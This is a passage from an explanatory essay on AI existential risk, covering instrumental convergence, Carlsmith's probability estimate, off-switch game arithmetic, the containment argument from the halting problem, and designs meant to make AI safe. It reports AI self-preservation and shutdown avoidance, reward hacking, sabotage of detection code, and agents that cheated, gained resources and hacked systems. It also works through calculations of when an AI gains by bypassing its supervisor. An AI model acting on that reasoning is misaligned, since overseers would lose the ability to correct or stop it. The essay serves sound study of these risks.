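A narrower objection concerns how long AI would stay near the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* says that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. On the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. Chess programs reached master strength in 1983 but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. A defender of the text agreed that the passage exaggerated.

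The difference affects the risk because, if AI of roughly human ability existed for several years first, people could use it to study and guard against stronger systems. The critic thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter window, perhaps a year between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence.

### Why superintelligent AI would pursue goals

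MIRI says an AI pursues a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has no feelings about winning, but it finds new moves that lead towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. MIRI argues that long, difficult projects require the same persistence because plans keep going wrong, and an AI that gave up or got sidetracked at the first obstacle could not finish them.

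Many capable systems might not work like this. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, revised 2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 20% chance that developers would have no strong incentive to build AI that plans and understands its own strategic position. Companies might instead combine many specialised programs, none of which planned very far ahead.

That possibility looks more remote now that agents are a main product of the leading AI companies. Commercially available models can complete software tasks that take people more than a day, and customers pay for that persistence. However, an agent that works on one user's request and then stops differs from a system that keeps the same aim from one job to the next. The argument is most worrying for systems with lasting aims, and for tasks so large that finishing them would take years and a great deal of power.

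### Whether training produces the intended goals

Developers reward behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever its program passes a test. It could learn to write correct programs or to make tests pass by any means. As long as cheating is impossible, the two aims produce identical results, and the developer can't tell which one the model has learned. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more generally that training on behaviour leaves many features of a system's goals undetermined.

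Trainers also make mistakes. In *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky points out that misinformed trainers will sometimes penalise an accurate answer and reward one that deceives them. A model trained this way may learn to say what its trainers believe.

MIRI compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. The analogy is loose, because developers inspect their results and start again, and nothing did this in evolution. Models are also trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up detailed information about what people value before anyone starts to shape their behaviour. MIRI replies that a model can have this information without acting on it, and can, for example, pass an ethics test without sharing the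 examiner's values.

Experiments can test part of this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same. The model had apparently generalised from deceiving its users rather than from writing insecure code.

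That training data was deliberately harmful, and the model misbehaved less often on a wider set of questions. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write software for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on some tasks when acting as an agent.

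When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

These results are good evidence that training can produce unintended aims, and that those aims can survive a standard fix. They are weaker evidence that this usually happens. The Anthropic team supplied the tricks and picked tasks where they would work, and neither experiment showed a model holding one stable goal over a long period. An optimist can also point out that the remedy was easy, although it depended on the researchers knowing that the model was cheating, which would be harder to detect in a model better at hiding it.

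### LeCun, Russell and the reason to stay switched on

The argument that a wrong goal would make AI dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims. Yann LeCun has long rejected the fear that AI would try to preserve itself or dominate people. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI has no such drive because it didn't. Pinker similarly mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", a line quoted in the discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*.

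At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* records that 67% of the audience backed the motion beforehand. By the end, only 3% had changed their minds, according to Munk Debates (2023). The shift favoured LeCun and Mitchell, so they won under the rules, though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

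Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, answered LeCun in an online exchange in 2019. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch the robot off before it gets there, and the robot can prevent this, then preventing it is part of the best plan for fetching coffee. The robot doesn't need instinct, hatred or love of power to do this, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

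A little arithmetic shows how general the point is. Let p be the chance that an AI achieves its goal if it keeps running, q the chance that the goal comes about anyway if someone switches it off, and s the chance of a switch-off. Preventing the switch-off raises the chance of success by:

s × (p − q)

If the coffee robot has a 95% chance of success while running, no chance once off, and a 10% chance of someone switching it off, preventing the shutdown raises its overall chance of success from 85.5% to 95%. Preventing shutdown helps with any goal that is more likely to be achieved if the AI keeps running. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal. It also applies to preventing changes to the goal, since a robot retrained to fetch tea will not fetch the coffee.

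The formula leaves out the downside of resisting. A weak system that fights its operators will probably lose, and then it will certainly be switched off, so it does better by complying. The incentive to resist grows as the system becomes more likely to succeed.

LeCun replied that the robot would have no more reason to stay on once the coffee arrived. He also argued that nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that developers could add new safeguards when they saw unexpected behaviour. If one machine did go wrong, he said, people could use another to stop it.

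Russell is right that a drive to survive doesn't have to be built in, because it can follow from the goal. LeCun is right that the danger depends on which goal, and a system with a small, finite task has much less to gain from resisting shutdown than one with an unlimited task. But his remedy assumes that developers can give the machine the objective and safeguards they want, and the experiments on training cast doubt on that. This is partly why LeCun favours different designs. Developers might also be able to give an AI an incentive to accept shutdown.

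Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares are not neutral, since they lead MIRI and wrote the book whose anniversary the article marks. The incidents fit instrumental convergence well, because outside resources help with many kinds of task. But they don't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, and there was no control group to compare them with.

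#### From staying on to pushing people aside

A system can avoid shutdown without harming anyone, but MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence with goals unrelated to people would harm them. It could use the matter and energy that people depend on. People could threaten it, for instance by building a rival. And its industry could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, much as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without disliking it.

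Pinker calls most such scenarios preposterous. His first example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. The example was meant to show that harm does not require malice, and an AI with a less absurd goal could still compete with people for the same resources.

Economists offer a better objection. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, so a superintelligence might find it worthwhile to keep trading with people. MIRI answers that trade stops being worthwhile for the stronger party when it gains more by taking what the weaker one has, and points to horses, which people largely stopped keeping for work once they had engines. The law also implies only that people would have something to sell, and doesn't guarantee that the price would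 buy enough food, land or energy to live on.

A few people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would recognise that harming people is wrong. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor basis for optimism. A program built to lose at chess gets better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, rather than starting to play to win.

### Whether people could resist

MIRI suggests thinking of superintelligent AI, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

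The speed is an assumption. Fast transistors don't guarantee fast thought, because a model needs an enormous number of operations to produce a single thought. Besides thought, new inventions need materials, workers and physical tests, so Pinker's point about experiment applies here. MIRI accepts that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, but replies that a fast thinker can reduce the number of slow tests it needs by planning carefully and running simulations, as the designers of space probes do.

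Carlsmith sees other obstacles. An AI that beats any individual person may still lose to large organisations with the best available technology, including other AI systems that do what those organisations want. Gathering money, factories and computing power is hard to hide. Increasingly serious failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements before any system was strong enough to win.

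Irving thinks the requirements are lower than that. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of his essay, an AI would need only four kinds of skill: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He considers these very close to what AI companies deliberately train for. But an AI that is good at all four could still fail against defenders who have similar tools.

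The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had some of these skills, and people still detected and stopped them. That fits Carlsmith's picture of failures that people catch and correct. It would also be likely if the agents were too weak or careless to avoid detection, as early ones probably would be. Correction becomes harder if capabilities rise within months, or if systems behave well until they are strong enough not to need to, and people may then have only one chance to get it right.

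Having several competing AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people. Carlsmith notes that no single person or government rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to it. If AI did most of the science and ran most of the economy, people could be in a similar position whichever system came out ahead.

A superintelligent system, meaning one that greatly exceeds the best humans at strategy, persuasion and invention, would almost by definition have good odds against them. It is more doubtful that a system would ever reach that position, because people would first face weaker systems that they might be able to stop.

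Someone who rejects this argument may still have reason to worry. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI would confer, and how much easier it would make creating dangerous technologies. Even an obedient system could help someone do terrible harm. Nielsen thinks many people have overlooked this danger because they find a rogue AI implausible and so dismiss existential risk.

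### How Carlsmith calculated about 5%

In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. His premises divide the argument differently from MIRI's. They concern AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect what it can do. Such AI could fall short of superintelligence.

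Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that wouldn't seek power is much harder than building an attractive one that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
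| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In full, the calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Advances since 2021 make the first figure look low. Raising it to 95% and keeping the others unchanged gives a total of about 7.5%. Even if both the feasibility of such AI and the incentive to build it were certain, the total would be only 9.9%. Most of the room for disagreement is in the three middle premises, which concern how hard alignment is, how much damage failures would do, and whether people could contain them.

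However, changing one figure at a time can be misleading. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to work on alignment and prepare defences, so the middle figures should probably rise too. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points brings the overall probability to 12%, more than twice the original. With low and high probabilities for the premises, Carlsmith got overall figures from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen above 10%.

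### Why long chains can understate the risk

Several readers thought the method itself lowered the final probability. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a ten-step argument more than a 35% chance of being right, however good the evidence for each step. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

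People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, that would be strong evidence that warnings had failed, companies had taken risks and governments had responded badly. Someone estimating the probability of the next premise should account for this, but may instead picture today's world with one accident added. Carlsmith lists both problems. He adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the risk he describes.

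In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, suggested reversing the question and asking how the world would reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely, instead of how it would avoid one. If safety required five things to go right, and each had a 90% chance given that the others did, the chance of failure would be 41%. The same reluctance to assign probabilities above 90% now makes the risk look larger. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued more simply that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the commenter like a lot.

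This doesn't prove that Carlsmith's estimate was too low. Some events do need many conditions, which are easy to miss when making a single overall guess. Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. That is a weak check, as he acknowledged, because he already had the longer version in mind. The best defence against the bias is to work through the question in several ways and see whether the answers agree.

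### What Irving means by 50%

Irving disclaims any precision in his estimate and doesn't present it as the product of a chain. He uses it to express that several of the most fundamental debates about AI are unresolved. He expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. In an earlier profile, TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, he called alignment solvable but said that progress was slow.

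Unresolved debates do not by themselves justify a 50% estimate. MIRI makes this point against optimists who treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely because nobody knows the details. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning isn't one half. Irving's figure therefore depends on his judgement that the two sides' arguments are about equally strong, and a reader who finds one side much stronger should choose a different number.

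The published estimates also differ in what they cover. MIRI's 90% assumes that governments don't respond aggressively. Carlsmith's figure runs to 2070 and includes a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. Pinker (2026) writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

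He is right that the calculations behind them don't justify much precision. But the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimates, so their imprecision doesn't show that it is small. American regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year. Spread evenly over the half-century to 2070, Carlsmith's original 5% is about one in 1,000 a year, ten times that target, and a damaged reactor is a far smaller disaster than the one Carlsmith describes. To show that superintelligent AI meets a similar standard, a sceptic would need evidence that the risk is at most a tenth of Carlsmith's original figure, and finding flaws in Irving's 50% doesn't provide it.

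## Whether people could switch off or contain a superintelligent system

Even an AI with dangerous goals would do little harm if people could always switch it off in time, or could tell it was dangerous before running it. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote this line and ask what would happen if the machine could disable the switch.

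### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, who also gave the example of the coffee-fetching robot, devised the game with three other people. The coffee robot has a reason to prevent its own shutdown because it treats its goal as certain. In the game, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, and it is uncertain what that is.

The robot has a possible action available and moves first. It can take it immediately, by disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing the person. It can propose the action and wait, which lets the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

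Let U be the value of the action to the person, which is negative if the action does harm, and let shutdown be worth zero. E[ ] is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the robot thinks each one is. Acting is therefore worth E[U]. If the person allows every good action and blocks every harmful one, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], because blocking a harmful action replaces a loss with zero.

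Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with a perfect supervisor never does worse by letting that person decide whether to switch it off, because the person's decision carries information that the robot lacks. Deferring is strictly better than the other options whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out to be good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

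### Supervisors who make mistakes

No one has perfect judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

Suppose the supervisor makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the action is good or harmful. If the robot is 60% confident, deferring is now worth:

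0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−10) = 4

That still beats acting, which is worth 2. But if the robot is 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so the robot does better by bypassing the supervisor.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect supervisor | Deferring to one who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
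| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a simple rule covers every case. If p is the robot's confidence and e is the supervisor's error rate, acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10 × (p − e). Deferring is better only if:

e < 1 − p

A robot will defer to a supervisor only if the supervisor is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the robot is 99% confident that it is right, for example, the supervisor must err less than 1% of the time.

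If the robot really is right 95% of the time, the person is better off, on average, when it acts without asking. But if the robot is 95% sure when actions of this kind are good only 60% of the time, it will still act, and the person will get an average of 2 instead of the 4 that deferring would have brought. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers need to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not very useful.

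Larger possible harms favour deference. If the bad outcome in the 95% case were −50 instead of −10, acting would be worth 7 and deferring 7.1. People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this in their model of human error, which makes deference look better than it does with a fixed 20% error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes.

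Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make an AI better off not deferring to a person. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Because deferring adds at most 0.5, Rob does better to book without asking if Alice's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, which it might be if she is lying or doesn't know what she wants. Neth also points out that Rob never loses by hearing Alice's answer if it can then choose what to do, but deferring means obeying the answer too.

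*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown when its supervisor lacks information, even if the supervisor reasons perfectly. For example, a warning light might come on while a robot is working. Carrying on after a warning usually does harm, so a sensible person would switch the robot off. But if the robot has checked and found that the light is faulty, it expects a benefit from carrying on and none from deferring to the person. Explaining this would help only if the person had time to listen and reason to believe the robot. A superintelligent system would often be in this position because it would know a great deal that its supervisors didn't.

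### Machines that have finished learning

The robot may not stay uncertain, because it can learn what people want by watching them. As its confidence approaches 100%, the human error rate at which it would still defer approaches zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised a version of this problem themselves. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were others, the robot might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide whether to act.

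MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raises it as an objection to the approach of Russell's research group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask people which colour they like but no reason to let them stop it.

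A machine that has learned correctly may do little harm when it stops deferring to people, because it already does what they want. But a flaw in how it learns could make it confident in a wrong answer. More evidence won't necessarily correct the error, because the machine would interpret that evidence, including people rushing to switch it off, in the same flawed way.

A defender of Russell's approach can reply that this objection is to machines that learn badly, and that uncertainty at least makes the machine cautious while it learns. That is fair, but it means the off switch is not an independent safeguard, because it depends on the designers having got the learning right, and people would need the switch most if the designers had got it wrong.

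*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error has a 10% chance of reversing a sign, so that the machine counts a large loss to the person as a large gain. Half the time, the action the machine favours would cause the person a loss of 50. A machine with the error takes that action whatever the person orders, so this loss happens 5% of the time. The average loss is therefore 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from the machine.

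If the designers instead hard-wire the machine to shut down on command, the person can gain 0.9 on average. Carey argues that obedience to the switch should depend on one small part of the system that people can check separately, rather than on the machine having the right beliefs about what people value.

Hard-wiring the off switch fails if the machine can avoid situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably solve this. A large reward makes it seek shutdown and do no useful work. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing leaves it indifferent, so any small advantage in avoiding the switch can lead it to do so. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is general. They show that if an agent meets some innocent-looking conditions, it will often interfere with its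 shutdown button, either by stopping people from pressing it or by getting them to press it, even at some cost to itself.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the machine five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference first and useful work last. In a one-step version of the game, the machine always waits for the person, however confident it is and however often the person errs. Over many steps, the guarantee is weaker and depends on how accurately the machine has learned each goal.

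*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a simpler proposal, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. The model might then defer reliably, or it might stop deferring in situations unlike those in training. Both proposals face the difficulty that current training shapes a model's goals only indirectly.

### The halting-problem argument

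Another way to stay safe would be to test an AI before running it, and run it only if it would do no harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no test can guarantee this. Their argument rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and every input.

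Suppose a perfect halting checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect halting checker:

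1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether running them would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then does something harmful.
4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
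5. Run Harm on HaltHarm. "Harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
6. Harm has now solved the halting problem for T. Since T could be any program, Turing's proof shows that Harm can't exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and does something forbidden only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem in November 2026, says that no such number exists, so the program is safe if the conjecture is true and unsafe if it is false. The program passed every test that Pérez-Acle ran, up to a million steps, but that doesn't show what it would do later.

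Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to AI by assuming that a superintelligent system could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. A guarantee that such a system was harmless would have to cover every program it might run.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is correct, but it proves less than the paper's title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, suggests. The Max Planck Society's press release has an even broader title, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that people can control advanced AI, but he notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs.

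No method can judge the safety of every program, but engineers can build programs whose safety they can show and refuse to run the rest. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge makes this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). In the same way, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

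Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has certain properties, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they think a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would have to be too general for such methods. CSER answers that even these problems are not arbitrary, and that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER's argument is more convincing. A laptop, for example, can run any program that fits in its memory, but its owner can set it to accept only approved ones.

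The proof also assumes that the checker must give a verdict on every program. It doesn't rule out a checker that never approves a harmful program but rejects some harmless ones. The Linux operating system already uses one for certain small add-on programs, approving those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest. Such a checker can reject a large share of safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny model programs, a very simple checker approved 72% of the safe programs with three internal states, but only 47% of those with five.

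Time limits also avoid the halting problem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI from operations already proved safe and designing it so that it always stops. Running even an ordinary program in isolation for a million steps will show whether it does anything forbidden in that time. However, Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case than running the program, so a check that is possible in principle may take far too long.

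Hard cases seem to be rare unless someone creates them. Among 2.2 million short programs that Pérez-Acle generated at random, about 1.6% did something forbidden, and a 128-step test caught them all. Pérez-Acle then designed programs to defeat particular checkers. Of eight checkers, only the one that ran each program for the full time limit always gave the right answer. A superintelligent system with a reason to deceive its checkers would be more like those programs than the random ones. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on a quick automatic check to approve such a system's code.

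These proofs treat harm as a single labelled operation, such as opening a safe. The bigger practical problem, which the theorem doesn't address, is that nobody has a mathematical definition of harming people or knows how to prove much about what a neural network with billions of weights will do. CSER accepts that complex AI could have unintended consequences even if it is predictable in principle.

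Alfonseca and colleagues' more careful conclusion is that a test for harm will, at best, have a tiny but nonzero error rate. People accept a tiny failure rate in aircraft. Whether the rate for a particular AI would be low enough depends on that AI and its tests, and can't be determined from computability theory.

### Why pulling the plug might not work

Many people answer more simply that someone could just pull the plug, which is mostly right for today's AI. The most capable models run on specialised chips in large data centres, whose operators can cut the power, and people stopped the agents that hacked Hugging Face. To stop a superintelligent system this way, someone would have to notice the danger in time, be willing to act, reach every copy, and be able to manage without the system afterwards.

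Managing without a superintelligent system after switching it off could be difficult. The Conscious Entities blog post *the kill switch* (2016) imagines a computer that runs air traffic control, where anyone who unplugs it must land all the planes with pencil and paper. The post also gives an engineer's answer, which is to keep backups and simpler substitutes and make sure that people can run the important parts by hand. Hospitals prepare for power cuts this way, and it could work for AI if people did it early enough. But idle backups cost money, and staff forget how to do jobs they never do.

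The physicist Anthony Aguirre warns that AI systems may one day be as hard to turn off as social media or the internet. People could depend on them emotionally as well as economically. A commenter on *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, predicted that switching off such systems would become unthinkable, even if everyone claimed to accept a 1% chance that they would lead to human extinction.

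The people who can switch off a system may also have the wrong incentives. In a hypothetical case, a shutdown would cost a company $100 million in lost business. A disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, but the company can lose only the $5 billion it is worth. A shutdown therefore makes financial sense for the company only if the chance of disaster is above 2%, though it makes sense for the world at anything above 0.01%. Between those two figures, the company would keep running a system that everyone else would want it to switch off.

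*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that when tests showed models planning to steal their own weights, companies found reasons to dismiss each case and kept the models online. The page doesn't say how many cases there were, and some of the reasons may have been good, since a model that fails an artificial test isn't necessarily dangerous in use. Still, a company that had to decide quickly whether a warning was real would have a financial reason to conclude that it wasn't.

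A superintelligent system could also be hard to switch off if copies of it were running on many computers. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes Yampolskiy challenging anyone to turn off a computer virus, or Bitcoin, which runs on many people's computers at once. The comparison is loose, because a virus is a small file that runs on almost any machine, while a leading AI model needs a lot of expensive hardware, which limits the number of places where a copy could run unnoticed. That limit would weaken if AI models came to need less hardware, or if a government was willing to run a copy that others wanted to shut down.

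*Can't we just unplug it?*, another posting of the *Un-unpluggability* essay, raises the question of who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something. A company can switch off its own data centre but not a rival's, and no one has the authority to switch off every data centre in the world. Agreement takes time, and the essay points out that a system could become powerful too quickly for people to react.

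The essay's main advice is to avoid building systems that people can't unplug. In practice, that would mean maintaining substitutes for them, limiting where copies can run, and settling in advance who can order a shutdown. People would have to pay for these precautions while the AI is behaving well, before knowing whether they would need them.

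## Designs meant to make superintelligent AI safe

Some researchers want to design AI so that it never becomes dangerous, rather than use off switches and tests to limit a system that may already be dangerous. In today's leading models, knowledge of the world, aims and restraint are all stored in the same billions of weights, so it is hard to inspect or change one separately from the others. Four prominent proposals would separate them in different ways.

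### LeCun's objective-driven AI

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for AI that is safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His system would plan each action by predicting its results. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts the outcome, and a cost module scores how bad that outcome would be. The actor then revises the plan to lower the score. A configurator prepares the other modules for the task.

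The system learns its world model from video and other sensory data. Engineers would write the most basic part of the cost module themselves, and training could not change it. They would add guardrails as extra costs.

Suppose a robot is carrying plates across a room and chooses the path with the lowest penalty. The short path has a time penalty of 2 and the long path has a time penalty of 5. A guardrail adds 100 to any plan that the world model predicts will end in a collision with a person. If the model predicts that a child will step into the short path, that path's penalty rises to 102 and the robot takes the long one. If the model fails to predict this, the penalty stays at 2 and the robot takes the short path, because even a guardrail that works correctly can respond only to what the world model predicts.

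LeCun wants the world model to predict abstract features instead of every pixel of a video, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That makes prediction manageable, but a guardrail can't respond to a feature the model leaves out. Long plans also need to be simplified. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Stuart Russell points out that nobody could plan a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle movements, so people plan at several levels of detail. A machine that did this would need guardrails at every level, because a guardrail that checked only the step "drive to the airport" couldn't detect whether the car would hit a pedestrian.

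Nobody has yet written guardrails for a superintelligent system. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun does not specify what they would be. It also finds that his design's separate world model and explicit plans would make it easier to see what the system expects to happen. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is more critical of the design and focuses on its hard-wired cost. The system can't unlearn a cost that can't change, but any mistake in that cost is also permanent, including one that gives the system an unintended reason to gain power.

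Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is an early version of the planning part. It learned mostly from video, and then planned the movements of robot arms that picked up and moved unfamiliar objects. Its goal was to match a picture of the desired result, so the experiment tested the world model but not the guardrails.

### Russell's machines that learn what people want

In Russell's approach, the machine works out the right goal from a person's behaviour, so nobody has to write it down. Researchers call this an assistance game, and the off-switch game is a simple case.

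*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the standard version. A person and a robot take turns acting and receive the same score, but only the person knows what earns points. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities after every human action. This version assumes that the person knows the starting probabilities, which is unlikely with a real machine.

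Until recently, researchers had solved such games only when there were very few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game based on the video game Minecraft. The person sees a plan of a house, one of more than 10^400 possible structures, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct block either of them places earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

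A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and cost it points. AssistanceZero instead predicts the goal and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search for a helpful move. In tests with a simulated person:

| | Share of house completed | Actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 71% | 200 |
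| With AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 |

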